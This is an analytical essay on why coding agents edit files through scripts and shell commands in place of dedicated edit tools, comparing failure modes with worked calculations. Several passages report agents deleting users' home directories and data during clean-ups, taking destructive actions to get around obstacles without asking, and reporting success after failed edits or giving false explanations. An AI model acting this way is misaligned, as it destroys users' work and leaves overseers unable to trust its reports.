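An agent might script a rename across a whole repository because that takes less work than editing each file, but this doesn't explain why Cursor's agent wrote, ran and deleted `fix_defaults.py` to change a few fields in one file. Other common explanations are that the edit tool has failed, that the model was trained to use a different edit tool, or that it is more familiar with Python and the shell.

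All three explanations could be true at once, but their predictions differ. If failures are the cause, scripts should follow rejected edit calls to the same file. If training is the cause, scripts should be most common in harnesses whose edit tools least resemble those in the model's training. If familiarity is the cause, agents should write scripts even when nothing has gone wrong, in whichever common language is available. So far the evidence is strongest for failures, though much of it comes from small or older models.

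### How exact matching fails

An exact-match edit tool accepts only a perfect copy of the old text. If the model writes four spaces where the file has a tab, the edit fails, even though the two can look identical on a screen.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an edit tool whose fallbacks show what else goes wrong. The tool tries an exact match first and then has eight fallbacks, each for a particular kind of mismatch. Some ignore indentation or trailing spaces, or treat any run of spaces as one. Another converts escape sequences, such as `\n` for a new line, into the characters they stand for. The loosest fallbacks locate a block by the first and last lines of the old text, then accept it if the lines between are similar enough.

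A perfect copy can also fail if the text occurs more than once, such as when a file sets `timeout = 30` in two functions. The model then has to copy more of the surrounding code, which gives it more chances to get a space wrong. *AT-AT* (2026), a method for improving tools using records of agents' runs, rewrote the description of the edit tool in OpenCode, another coding agent. The new description includes an instruction to re-read the file when a match fails and copy the exact bytes.

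The file may also have changed since the model read it, for example because the agent ran a code formatter. Fan and colleagues' harness rejects edits to such files and to files that the model has read only in part. Neither rule applies to shell commands, so an agent that has read only 50 lines of a long file can change it immediately with `sed`, but would have to read the whole file before using the edit tool.

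Developers disagree about how closely the old text in an edit must match the file. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 agents, found that Google's Gemini CLI is much more lenient than Claude Code. Gemini CLI tries an exact match, then a looser one for whitespace, then a pattern, then an approximate match. If all of those fail, it asks a language model to repair the old and new text. Mistral Vibe, by contrast, replaced its approximate matching with exact matching. If failed matches are a major cause of scripts, Gemini CLI should write fewer of them, but a study of source code can't test that.

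Older agents often failed to match the text they wanted to replace. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,000 trajectories from SWE-agent and OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified, run with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Devstral Small and Claude Sonnet 4. It looked for edits that failed because the old text was missing or ambiguous, and for edits that did nothing because the old and new text were identical. These problems also appeared in successful attempts, but they were more common in unsuccessful ones, especially missing text. The weaker models had more of them than Claude Sonnet 4.

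Such failures cost money even when the agent eventually succeeds. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) tested agents with an edit tool that works on the structure of the code, then took the tool away so they had to use string replacement. With GPT-5 mini, the cost rose by 38.7%, while accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points. The paper attributes part of the increase to failed matches and part to edits that matched but left broken code, so the figure doesn't measure match failures alone.

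A script gets around a failed match only if it searches for something looser or doesn't need the old text at all. The batch script for the `timeout` task also looks for exact strings, so it would stop at the same misplaced space. But `sed` can match one distinctive word and ignore the indentation around it, or replace line 40 whatever that line contains, and a Python program can overwrite the whole file. Both also avoid the structured arguments of an edit call, which are a separate source of errors.

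### What agents do after a failed edit

In October 2025, a Cursor user reported in *Edit tool issues in Cursor CLI* that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could no longer use the edit tool reliably. More and more edits failed, until the agent switched to writing a Python script. Cursor acknowledged that the tool had been unreliable lately and said it was investigating. Another user had the same trouble with Haiku 4.5 but found that Sonnet 4.5 could edit the same projects without problems.

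In *Why are the edit tools so flaky?*, users described similar failures with earlier models. One had trouble with Gemini 2.5 and, less often, Claude 3.7, particularly in files over 700 lines. Another watched the agent add text to a file with `echo`, apparently because it couldn't edit the file directly.

The best numerical evidence is the audit of the Pi agent in *Before the First Edit?*. The runs came from Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PAUSE*, who used Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model. Their system waited for the agent's first call to edit source code, blocked it and inserted a plan from a stronger model. The audit looked at the 136 runs that had changed an existing Python file without ever triggering the plan:

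| What the log contained | Runs |
|---|---:|
| A failed edit call to a file that later changed | 128 |
| A failed call with one particular error in its arguments | 125 |
| A failed call, then a likely shell write to the same file | 90 |
| The same sequence, with a later write that reported no error | 76 |

Pi's edit tool expects a list of edits, each with separate fields for the old and new text. In the common error, the model had apparently sent plain text in place of one of those edits. The error was unrelated to whitespace or repeated text.

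These counts exaggerate the connection between failures and scripts, since the selection favours runs with shell writes. In 260 of the other runs, Patel and colleagues' system intercepted an edit call and inserted a plan. Only four of those contained a likely shell write to an existing Python source file before the plan arrived, though the search would have missed some indirect writes, so the true number could be higher. So this model normally tried the edit tool first and turned to the shell when its calls failed, as the failure explanation predicts.

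In *PAUSE*, the inserted plan raised the resolve rate by 6 percentage points in Pi, compared with about 15 in SWE-agent and 17 in OpenHands. *PAUSE* suggests that Pi gained less partly because the agent sometimes changed source code through the shell before its first edit tool call. The audit suggests a correction to this explanation, because in most of the audited runs the agent had already called the edit tool and received an error before it changed code through the shell.

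Not every model switches to another approach, such as writing a script, after an edit fails. In one run that Liu and colleagues describe, Devstral Small tried and failed 183 times to replace text in the same file before it reached the cost limit.

Other agents fall back on a cruder edit when a patch fails. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports on an investigation into complaints that Codex had got worse around the launch of gpt-5-codex. According to the report, the model was usually very good at writing patches, and the harness prompted it to try again when it occasionally wrote an incorrect one. But some users' reports showed the model deleting and recreating a file after a failed patch.

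Deleting and re-creating a file after a failed patch can produce the right file, but the user might interrupt the agent after the deletion, or the second patch might fail too. OpenAI planned to improve future models so that they wouldn't do this, and to limit risky sequences of edits in the meantime. It didn't say how often the problem occurred. The finding shows that a failed edit changes what the agent does next, but not that it leads to a script, because the agent can delete and re-create a file using only `apply_patch`.

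Sometimes the agent switches because its instructions tell it to. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, prompts the agent to rewrite the whole file or use `sed` if string replacement fails more than twice on the same target. Guidance in *Complementary RL* (2026) recommends saving a corrected copy to a temporary location after repeated failures, then replacing the original with it. When an agent has instructions like these, a script after a failed edit is little evidence of what the model would have done without them.

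Failed patches also don't explain the result of OpenAI's prompt test very well. Telling Codex to use `apply_patch` eliminated almost all scripted edits, but it shouldn't have made the model's patches much more accurate. Perhaps few of those scripts had followed a failed patch, or perhaps they had, and the model could have recovered just as well by writing another patch.

### Ronacher's analysis of malformed edit calls

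Pi's edit tool has caused trouble for much stronger models too. In *Better Models*, a blog post from July 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher investigated why Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields to their edit calls. For the first change in the `timeout` task, such a call might look like this:

```json
{
  "path": "src/client.py",
  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "settings[\"timeout\"]",
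      "newText": "settings[\"timeout_s\"]",
      "requireUnique": true
    }
  ]
}
```

Pi's schema, the formal description of the arguments it accepts, has no field called `requireUnique`, so the harness rejects the call and prompts the model to retry. Ronacher saw many other invented names, including `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes`, `cost` and `newText2`. In the failed calls he inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte, and the calls failed because the model had added invented fields at the end.

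The error depended heavily on context. Ronacher couldn't produce it with a fresh request to edit a file. He needed transcripts from another user, Petr Baudis, in which the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem. When he continued Baudis's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time.

Removing the thinking blocks, which hold the model's earlier reasoning, from the history cut the failure rate in half. Turning on strict tool invocation eliminated the failures in Ronacher's runs. In strict mode, the provider appears to restrict the model's output during generation so that it can't include a field the schema doesn't allow.

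Older Claude models didn't have this problem. Claude Opus 4.5 adapted exceptionally well to unfamiliar edit tools when it came out, so Ronacher expected newer models to be at least as flexible. The Codex models he tested didn't have the problem either, though he had no access to GPT-5.6. He didn't test Claude Fable, because he wasn't sure whether Anthropic's safeguards would silently switch him to Opus.

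Ronacher hypothesises that Anthropic now trains its models in Claude Code or something very similar. Claude Code's edit tool has a simpler format than Pi's list of edits. Ronacher also examined Claude Code's compressed, hard-to-read code and found that the program tolerates many mistakes. For example, it accepts `old_str` in place of `old_string`, repairs broken Unicode characters and silently drops fields it doesn't recognise.

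This matters because reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. If the harness quietly repairs a malformed call, the task can still succeed and earn the same reward as it would with a correct call, so training does little to discourage invented fields. The model also gets more practice with one format, which could make it worse at using others.

Ronacher also guesses at why the invented names vary so much. Opus 4.8 may have learned that an edit can end with one optional field, such as `replace_all` in Claude Code. Pi's edits have no such field, so the model has no learned name to use and makes up a plausible one each time. The extra fields appear just after a long passage of code, where the model must either close the edit or start another field.

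The hypothesis fits these observations well, but most of the evidence for it is indirect. Ronacher can't see how Anthropic trains its models, and the 20% figure comes from a single user's session. Strict mode would block invented fields whatever their cause, so its success doesn't show what caused them. It is also unclear why removing the thinking blocks should help if the problem comes from training.

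Older Claude models coped with Pi's format, which is the best reason to think that something in the newer models' training is responsible. A simpler explanation is that the format is hard to write, because the model has to put long passages of code inside a list of objects and escape every quotation mark and line break, but the older models had to do this too.

Ronacher's post is about malformed calls and doesn't report that either model stopped using the edit tool and wrote a script. It is an inference that a model may switch to the shell, which works much the same way everywhere, if its edit calls keep failing in an unfamiliar harness. The Qwen3-Coder runs make this more plausible, because that model used the same harness and made mistakes in the same list of edits, and shell writes probably often followed. In the Django run described earlier, though, Qwen3-Coder got the same error three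 times in a row, while Opus 4.8 got the call right about four times in five even in the problematic session, so trying again would usually have been enough for Opus.

A mismatch between tools also can't explain why models write scripts in their own developer's harness. Willison (2026), commenting on Ronacher's post, says OpenAI has talked about training its models to use `apply_patch`. Yet the 22% figure and the complaints on GitHub, including the September 2026 report about GPT-6 Astra, all come from Codex, where `apply_patch` is the standard edit tool. If training on one format were the main cause of scripted edits, they should be rarest in Codex.

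Willison asks whether harnesses such as Pi should include several edit tools and choose the best one for each model. Aider already does something like this with its 13 edit formats. If Ronacher is right, matching the tool to the model should reduce malformed calls, but the effect on scripts would depend on how many of them agents wrote in response to malformed calls.

### What technical reports say about training

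Several 2026 reports on how developers trained models to use tools support the idea that a model can become too dependent on one format. None of them connects this to scripted edits.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model on tool calls in many formats, including JSON, XML and styles that resemble Python and TypeScript, so that it would learn how to use tools in general instead of memorising one format. The model did better on SWE-bench Verified as the number of formats increased, with the amount of data and the training method unchanged.

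The KwaiKAT team warns in its *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) that training in one fixed harness can cause a model to overfit to its interface. The team randomly varied the prompts and the tools' names, arguments and output formats, while keeping what the tools did the same. It also scored how the model worked, including how thoroughly it explored the code, how small its patch was and how well it checked the result. The listed qualities don't include which tool made the edit, so the scoring may not have distinguished a script from a direct edit if the patches were equally good.

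Some models learn from examples to edit through the shell. For *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected 107,000 trajectories from larger models working in OpenHands and mini-swe-agent, and used them to train smaller models. Because mini-swe-agent offers only a bash shell, every edit in its trajectories went through the shell. After this training, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking solved 64.3% of SWE-bench Verified in mini-swe-agent, and reinforcement learning raised that to 67.5%. A model trained this way could keep writing scripts even in a harness that has an edit tool, but Peng and colleagues don't report whether their models did.

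Changing the harness doesn't always make a model worse. Peng and colleagues also trained a personal assistant, which solved 59.6% of its tasks in at least one of three attempts. The same model reached 73.9% with a different harness, ZeroClaw. The tasks involved work such as handling email, so the results aren't evidence about editing code, but they show that a better harness can outweigh any loss from unfamiliar tools.

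Users often blame reinforcement learning for scripted edits, on the theory that it rewards whatever gets the task done. That is a reasonable guess, but measurements in *LEGO-RL* (2026) suggest that the effect depends on the harness. The study compared tool use at the beginning and end of reinforcement learning in two harnesses:

| Harness and type of call | Start | End |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenHands: inspecting files through the shell | 20.1% | 9.7% |
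| OpenHands: dedicated view command | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| Claude Code: inspecting files through the shell | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Code: dedicated file tools | 37.8% | 32.0% |

In OpenHands, the model came to use the shell much less for reading files. In Claude Code, it used the dedicated file tools somewhat less and the shell slightly more. The table doesn't separate edits from other file operations, and the two harnesses offer different tools, so it doesn't show how the use of scripted edits changed. But it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always pushes a model toward the shell.

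Malformed calls became less common in both harnesses. This suggests that reinforcement learning in Claude Code doesn't necessarily make a model's calls sloppier there. It doesn't contradict Ronacher, who is concerned with models moving to a harness they weren't trained in.

### Familiarity with Python and the shell

People have been publishing Python programs and shell commands for decades, while formats such as OpenAI's patch grammar are only a few years old. A model's training data therefore contains far more examples of code that opens a file and changes it than of calls to any one edit tool. The same reasoning applies to differences between edit formats. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* attributes some patch errors to how little the fragments in a patch look like ordinary code.

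Ronacher made a similar argument about tools in general in *Your MCP Doesn't Need 30 Tools* (2025), a year before his analysis of Pi. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect tools to a model. Ronacher built an MCP server with one tool, which runs Python code. He wanted Claude to control other programs using pexpect, an old Python library with 36 functions in its main class. He let the model write ordinary Python that called those functions instead of turning them into separate tools.

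Claude used this to debug a crashing program and found the cause in about seven tool calls. Ronacher attributed the success largely to how much the model already knew about pexpect. He found it could be very frustrating to get agents to use a command-line tool that had unusual syntax and was missing from the training data.

This is one programmer's experience, and it concerns controlling programs, not editing files. In his other, less successful experiment, he replaced about 30 tools for controlling a web browser with a single tool that ran JavaScript, but it didn't yet perform better than the originals. A familiar language evidently isn't always enough to beat good dedicated tools.

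Some reports describe Codex turning to Ruby or Node after users tried to deal with its Python edits. Familiarity fits these reports, since a model that knows many languages has many ways to write a short editing program. Familiarity could also explain `fix_defaults.py`, if the agent wrote it without trying the edit tool first.

But familiarity with Python can't be a sufficient explanation, because every leading model has seen huge amounts of it and scripted edits would then be nearly universal. In the Pi runs, Qwen3-Coder usually called the edit tool first, and in OpenAI's test, Codex almost stopped using scripts when given a different prompt. Knowing a language well also doesn't make it easy to edit files through the shell. Ronacher saw Claude Sonnet and Opus struggle to pass line breaks and control characters in shell commands, and sometimes encode the text in base64 to get it through.

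Familiarity probably matters most in combination with the other causes. An agent whose edit call has just failed needs another way to change the file, and nearly every model can write a short Python program. A script is also a familiar alternative when a bulk change would take many edit calls.

### Why a model's own explanation is weak evidence

An agent's explanation of why it wrote a script may be wrong, even though asking for one is the simplest way to find out. The model writes the explanation the same way it writes any other text, and the harness doesn't check whether it matches what actually caused the choice.

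Some possible causes are also invisible to the model. It can accurately report a failed edit call because the call is in the conversation, but the effects of training aren't recorded there. If Opus 4.8 adds `requireUnique` to an edit because of what Anthropic rewarded months earlier, nothing in the prompt would show that, and the model could only guess.

The Cursor agent that blamed `.cursorignore` gave a wrong reason, since the file was empty. A model can also leave out a failure that did happen. In *Gemini 3 Pro constantly failing to edit files*, a user describes seeing a message that the model had produced a malformed edit, but the model carried on and reported success. When the user pointed out the failure, the model's reasoning mentioned an error about the target text not being found. It isn't clear whether the model had overlooked that error earlier or hadn't yet received it.

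These are single cases, so they can't show how often such explanations are wrong. Even a true explanation may be too vague to help much. An agent that calls a script "simpler" could mean that the script saves steps, that the edit tool has just rejected two calls, or that Python is easier to write than a patch.

The trajectory is more useful because it records whether an edit call failed, which file it was for and what the agent did next. This let the Pi audit connect failed calls to shell writes without relying on the model's account of them. But neither training nor familiarity appears as an event in the log, so separating their effects would take an experiment that changes the available tools while keeping the model and the task the same.

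## How do direct and scripted edits go wrong?

A direct edit usually fails in one place, and the edit tool returns an error, whereas a script can make a mistake everywhere it edits and still exit without an error. But an agent that makes 40 direct edits has 40 chances to make a mistake, while a correct script handles all 40 places. The safer choice depends mostly on how many places need to change and whether anything checks the result before it is written to disk.

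### Failures of direct edits

A rejected edit does no damage, and the agent can try again, but a series of edits can still stop partway. Claude Code can't group edits to several files into one all-or-nothing change, according to *Chapter 6* of sugarforever's online guide comparing it with Codex. If the seventh of the 12 `timeout` edits fails and the agent gives up, six files use the new name and six still use the old one, though the trajectory does contain the error.

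An edit that the tool accepts can do more harm than one it rejects, because the tool can't check whether the new text is right. A model that types `timeouts` instead of `timeout_s` in one file gets the usual success message, and so does a model that makes 12 correct edits and misses a thirteenth place that needed the same change.

Edit tools also have bugs. In November 2025 OpenAI fixed a bug in how `apply_patch` renamed files in a Git worktree, an extra working copy of a repository. The tool worked out the new path relative to the main copy, so the file ended up outside the worktree. A proposed fix to OpenAI's Codex code dealt with a tool that mixed up two working directories. The model repeatedly tried to find out why its patches failed, and sometimes used Python or JavaScript to make the changes instead.

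Using the edit tool for the wrong job can also destroy data. In 2026 Codex corrupted PDF files by using `apply_patch` when it only needed to rename them. A patch tool treats a file as text, but much of a PDF is compressed binary data. A program that decodes those bytes as text and writes them back can easily change them. The shell's `mv` command would have renamed the files without reading their contents.

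The instructions may have contributed. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex prompt includes a preference for dedicated tools, and a model that took it literally would use a patch to rename a PDF, since the patch format can also move files. Binary files cause trouble in other harnesses too. *When Coding Agents Meet Binary Files*, by timetobuildbob, describes a bug in code that read the existing file as text to prepare a preview before saving. If the file was an image, a database or a PDF, this raised an error, which is much better than damaging the file.

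### Failures of scripts

The simplest script for the `timeout` task, `sed 's/timeout/timeout_s/g'`, also changes `connect_timeout` to `connect_timeout_s`. The result is still valid Python, so it passes a syntax check, and the program fails only when other code uses the old name. If the agent runs the command again, `timeout_s` becomes `timeout_s_s`. The word boundaries in the earlier rule script prevent both problems, though that script would still break the `subprocess` call.

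A script can also fail to find the text it is meant to replace, and neither `sed` nor Python's `replace` method reports this. If the script ends with `print("Updated 12 files")`, it prints that message even if it changed no files. The model wrote the message before the script ran, so it isn't evidence that anything changed.

Quoting errors can occur when a command passes through several programs with different rules for special characters. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) describes a user who asked for a PowerShell script to delete Python's cache folders. The script used a backslash to protect the quotation marks around a path, then passed the command to `cmd.exe`, an older Windows shell. `cmd.exe` cut the path to a single backslash, which in Windows means the root of the current drive. The command deleted the contents of the user's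 F: drive, including project files, without confirmation. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* identifies the model as GPT-5.3 Codex.

Encoding errors can spread through a project unnoticed. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex VSCode*, users describe Codex corrupting accented letters and other special characters. One participant blamed PowerShell's commands for reading and writing files, which can assume an old Windows encoding when the file is in UTF-8. A suggested fix was to tell Codex to use `apply_patch`, or Python with an explicit encoding. Another user still had corrupted text in a new project with GPT-5.1.

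Even the five-line rule script shown earlier has a fault of this kind. Python converts Windows line endings to plain newlines when it reads a text file, and on Linux it writes the file back with Linux endings. The script writes every Python file under `src`, whether or not it found a match, so on Linux it would change every line of any file there that has Windows endings. Claude Code's edit tool preserves a file's line endings, as sugarforever notes.

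A script can also stop halfway, for example when it hits a file it has no permission to write or when the harness ends it at the time limit. Python's error message normally shows the line where the script stopped, but not which files it had already changed. The agent then has to inspect the files before it can safely run the script again, especially if a second run would rename `timeout_s` to `timeout_s_s`.

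### A simple break-even model

A small calculation shows how the number of places affects the comparison. Its error rates are invented for illustration.

Suppose each direct edit has a probability p of ending up wrong. This leaves out edits that the tool rejects and the model then corrects. If the errors are independent, the probability that all n edits are right is:

```text
(1 - p)^n
```

A rule script is right with probability q, however many places it changes. The script is the better choice once (1 - p)^n, the probability that all n direct edits are right, falls below q. This happens when n exceeds log(q) / log(1 - p). For small error rates, this threshold is roughly (1 - q) / p, the script's error rate divided by the error rate of one direct edit.

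With p = 0.5% and q = 95%, direct edits win up to 10 places and the script wins from 11:

| Places to change | All direct edits right | Rule script right |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99.5% | 95% |
| 10 | 95.1% | 95% |
| 11 | 94.6% | 95% |
| 40 | 81.8% | 95% |

Modest changes in the assumptions move the crossing point a long way. If the model gets only one edit in 1,000 wrong, direct edits are more reliable for up to 51 places. If it gets one in 50 wrong, the script is more reliable from three places upward. The accuracy of the rule matters just as much. With p back at 0.5%, a script whose rule is right 99% of the time is more reliable from three places upward, but one whose rule is right 80% of the time is not more reliable until there are 45.

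So no fixed number of edits is the right threshold for every job. Renaming a distinctive identifier such as `parse_invoice_v2` has a high q, because almost nothing else in the code will match. Renaming `timeout` could have a q well below 95%, because the word is common in Python code.

### Where the assumptions fail

With a batch script, the model still writes every replacement, so the overall chance of error grows with the number of places instead of staying at a constant q. The model can also make a mistake in the code around the list. If that code is right 99% of the time, a batch script for 40 places succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.995^40, or 81%, slightly worse than the 82% for direct edits. A batch script can save steps, but it doesn't make the model's individual decisions more accurate. It also needs its own matching checks to keep p as low as it is with the edit tool.

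For a rule script, q probably falls as the number of places grows, because a larger codebase has more exceptions, such as the `subprocess` call, that the rule handles wrongly. If each place has a 0.1% chance of being an exception, the script's success rate at 40 places drops from 95% to 91%, and the crossing point moves from 11 places to 13. The script is still well ahead on large jobs unless exceptions are much more common.

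Mistakes in direct edits aren't fully independent either. A model that has misunderstood the task may make the same mistake at all 12 places, much as a script with a wrong rule would. But when it edits directly, the model sees the surrounding code each time, so it may notice at the fifth file that something doesn't fit, which it can't do while a script is running.

The calculation's biggest weakness is that it counts any imperfect result as one failure. At 40 places, about nine in ten of the failed series of direct edits would contain exactly one wrong edit, while a wrong rule in a script might damage all 40. If a wrong rule damages every place, the script would leave an average of 2 wrong places per run and direct edits would leave 0.2. Direct edits would leave a tenth as many wrong places however many there are to edit, even though the script is more likely to get all 40 right.

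How much the number of damaged items matters depends on how easily someone can find and undo the damage. Forty identical mistakes in a repository under version control may be easier to spot and reverse than one subtle mistake. With live data, the number matters much more. dev.ua's *Now I have no idea how to explain this to my boss* describes a clean-up script by Codex that was meant to compare the files in a company's cloud storage with the references in its database and delete unneeded files. The script left only 34 kilobytes out of 3 terabytes, though the data was saved in the end.

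### Checking before writing

Schmid's payment script runs a count check, stopping before it writes anything if the number of matches is wrong. The rule script for the `timeout` task could do the same with a single total:

```python
import re
from pathlib import Path

expected = 12
found = 0
pending = {}

for path in Path("src").rglob("*.py"):
    text, n = re.subn(r"\btimeout\b", "timeout_s", path.read_text())
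    if n:
        found += n
        pending[path] = text

if found != expected:
    raise SystemExit(f"expected {expected} matches, found {found}")

for path, text in pending.items():
    path.write_text(text)
```

If the `subprocess` call is also in the code, the script finds 13 matches and stops without changing any files. The agent can look at the extra match and write a narrower rule. This version also doesn't touch files that have no match, which limits line-ending problems.

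Suppose the check catches 80% of wrong scripts. With q = 95%, the results of a single run are:

- 95% of runs make the right change.
- 4% stop with an error and change nothing.
- 1% make a wrong change without any warning.

The check turns most silent damage into an error that the agent can respond to, though it doesn't improve the script. If the agent rewrites the script once after such an error, and the second version is as likely to be right as the first, the share of right results rises to 98.8%. With 40 places to edit, silent damage would affect about 1% of runs with the script and 18% with direct edits. The script would still leave more wrong places on average, 0.4 against 0.2, because each bad run gets many more places wrong. The check would have to catch 90% of wrong scripts to make the two averages equal.

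The 80% is made up, like the other figures, and a careless check would catch far less. The model has to get the expected number independently of the rule, because searching with the same pattern will always give the same count. It has to read the matches and decide how many really refer to the setting, which uses some of the tokens the script was supposed to save.

A total can also be correct because two errors cancel out. If the pattern misses one place where the program reads the setting under another name, but wrongly matches the `subprocess` call, the script still finds 12 matches and goes ahead. A count also doesn't detect a wrong replacement, so a script that writes `timeouts` in all the right places would pass. Running the tests and reading the diff can catch these errors before anyone relies on the change.

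Even when a script writes all its files at the end, the change could be left incomplete, for example if the disk fills up after the seventh file. The practical remedy is to commit the code to Git first, so that one command can restore every file. Git can also apply a patch to many files at once with `git apply`, which by default changes nothing if any part of the patch fails to match. Codex's code for running this command, reproduced in docs.rs' *codex_git/apply.rs*, includes an optional dry run that lists the paths a patch would change. With these protections, a multi-file patch makes direct edits as safe as the script above.

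### Clean-ups that deleted users' files

In the worst documented failures, a script or command deleted far more than the agent intended. These deletions come from the same faults as bad editing scripts, such as a path that expands to something unexpected, though they aren't strictly edits.

The best-known case began on 10 July 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. The investor Matt Shumer was using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's highly autonomous Ultra mode. During a clean-up, a second agent reviewing the work expanded the variable `$HOME` incorrectly and ran a command to delete Shumer's whole home directory. Shumer stopped it, but most of the files were already gone.

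On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said OpenAI had investigated a "handful" of reports (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most commonly, the user had given Codex full access, with no sandbox to limit which files a command could reach and no automatic review of risky actions. The model tried to point `$HOME` at a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

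This mistake is easy to make in the shell. In Bash, a command such as `HOME=/tmp/work python3 test.py` changes the variable for that one program only. If the next command deletes `$HOME`, it deletes the user's own home directory, because the variable still has its original value there. A model that treats the change as still in force won't flag the command as wrong. Sottiaux's statement doesn't give the exact commands, so this is only one way it could have happened.

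OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. It had also recorded in the model's system card, a document about its testing, that the model could try to get around an obstacle by taking a destructive action instead of asking the user, especially if the prompt told it to be very persistent. This can happen even after a correct edit. Joey Kudish, a developer, said the model had finished the task correctly before it began a damaging clean-up, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

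OpenAI released fixes in August. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion before running it, and that OpenAI closed one way users could turn on full access by accident. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME` and gave the model further safety training. Checking the target, like a count check, compares what a command is about to do with what the model meant.

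This happens with more than one model and more than one company's agent. In December 2025, Willison quoted the command Claude Code had used to delete most of a user's Mac. It listed three project folders and then, by mistake, `~/`, the home directory. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a Claude Code user whose project contained a folder named `~`. When the agent tried to delete that folder without putting its name in quotation marks, the shell expanded the name to the home directory. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

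An edit tool could hardly cause damage on this scale. Claude Code's edit tool can't delete a directory, and `apply_patch` can delete only files listed individually in the patch. But public reports can't show how often scripts go this wrong, because people are much more likely to post about losing a home directory than about a clean-up that worked.

A sandbox limits the damage without relying on the model to write a correct command. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex enforces the user's limits on files and network access on macOS, Linux and Windows. Such limits stop a mistaken command from deleting a home directory that it has no permission to change. But the sandbox can't prevent a bad rename inside the project, because the agent needs permission to edit those files.

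### Kreinin's case for saved scripts

Most of the commands in these incidents were written for one use, and the user had little chance to read them first. The programmer Yossi Kreinin (2026) objects to this habit in *LLMs struggle with the shell, too*, and wants agents to write more scripts, unlike the Cursor and Codex users who complained about them. Kreinin says agents tend to improvise long shell commands instead, apparently to avoid cluttering the project with files, and thinks they are as bad at this as people are.

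Kreinin's example is a debugging job with two versions of a program in two directories. The agent has to repeatedly build both, run them and compare the output. When agents use separate commands, they keep forgetting to rebuild or end up in the wrong directory. They get it right if Kreinin asks for a script, but they soon go back to separate commands, even with the instruction to use a script in their configuration file and in a "long-term memory" file.

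This fits the break-even model quite well. Each round of building and comparing gives the agent another chance to leave something out, so a session without omissions becomes less likely with each round. A script sets the order of the commands once, and the benefit comes from running it repeatedly. An editing script that the agent runs once and deletes doesn't have this benefit.

Another advantage of a saved script is that a person can read and run it. Kreinin did this and found that an agent's script for comparing images reported a match when the images were different. A wrong checking script is particularly harmful because it gives the agent a reason to stop looking for the error. The false match would have been much harder to trace if the agent had deleted the script after one run, as Cursor's agent did with `fix_defaults.py`.

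Kreinin's post is short, names no models and gives no counts, so it is better evidence of one experienced programmer's frustration than of a measured difference. Kreinin also mentions that the user can approve the Python interpreter once instead of approving many shell commands. The agent can then run any Python program without asking, including one that deletes files, and Kreinin takes this as a sign of how little such permission prompts protect anyone.

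## What happens when agents get only a shell, only Python or a full set of tools?

Coding agents fix about as many bugs with only a shell as with a full set of tools, if the model uses a shell well. Two controlled studies from 2026 varied the tools while keeping the model and tasks the same. Simple dedicated tools made a small model more reliable, and two models fixed far fewer bugs without such tools. Some of the stronger models cost less to run when they could combine several operations in one command. All the models in these two studies are now less capable than the leading ones, but a third study, from October 2026, included Claude Opus 5.5.

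### Six interfaces with similar capabilities

Xu and colleagues built six sets of tools that let an agent do roughly the same things in different ways:

- a bash shell and nothing else
- the shell plus simple tools for searching, viewing part of a file, replacing an exact string and creating a file
- Python only, where the agent acts by writing blocks of code instead of making tool calls (a code-as-action interface)
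- the shell plus a search tool that takes questions in ordinary language and passes them to a second copy of the model
- the shell plus a tool for recording hypotheses about the bug
- the shell plus a scratchpad for notes

The last two made little difference, because the models mostly used them to write down reasoning they would have produced anyway.

The tasks were 65 issues from SWE-bench Live, a collection of recent bugs in public code repositories. The researchers picked 25 of the collection's 100 repositories at random and took at most five issues from each. Qwen3Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each tried every issue 10 times with every set of tools, for 11,700 attempts in all. These repeats are the study's main strength, because an agent can solve an issue on one attempt and fail on the next with nothing changed.

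Each model's resolve rate (the share of attempts that fixed the issue) was similar with all six sets of tools. The researchers had expected this because they designed the sets to have similar capabilities. The choice of tools made more difference to how consistently the agents succeeded and how much work they did.

### Measuring consistency with pass^k

Two agents with the same resolve rate can differ a lot in how reliable they are. Suppose one agent solves each of two tasks in five out of ten attempts, while another always solves the first task and never solves the second. Both have a resolve rate of 50%, but a user can rely only on the second agent, and only for the first task.

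The measure pass^k captures this. It is the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is:

```text
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the formula gives the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds on 8 attempts out of 10, pass^5 is C(8, 5) / C(10, 5), which is 56 / 252, or 0.22. With the same results, pass^7 is 0.07. The value of pass^9 is zero because any nine of the ten attempts include at least one failure.

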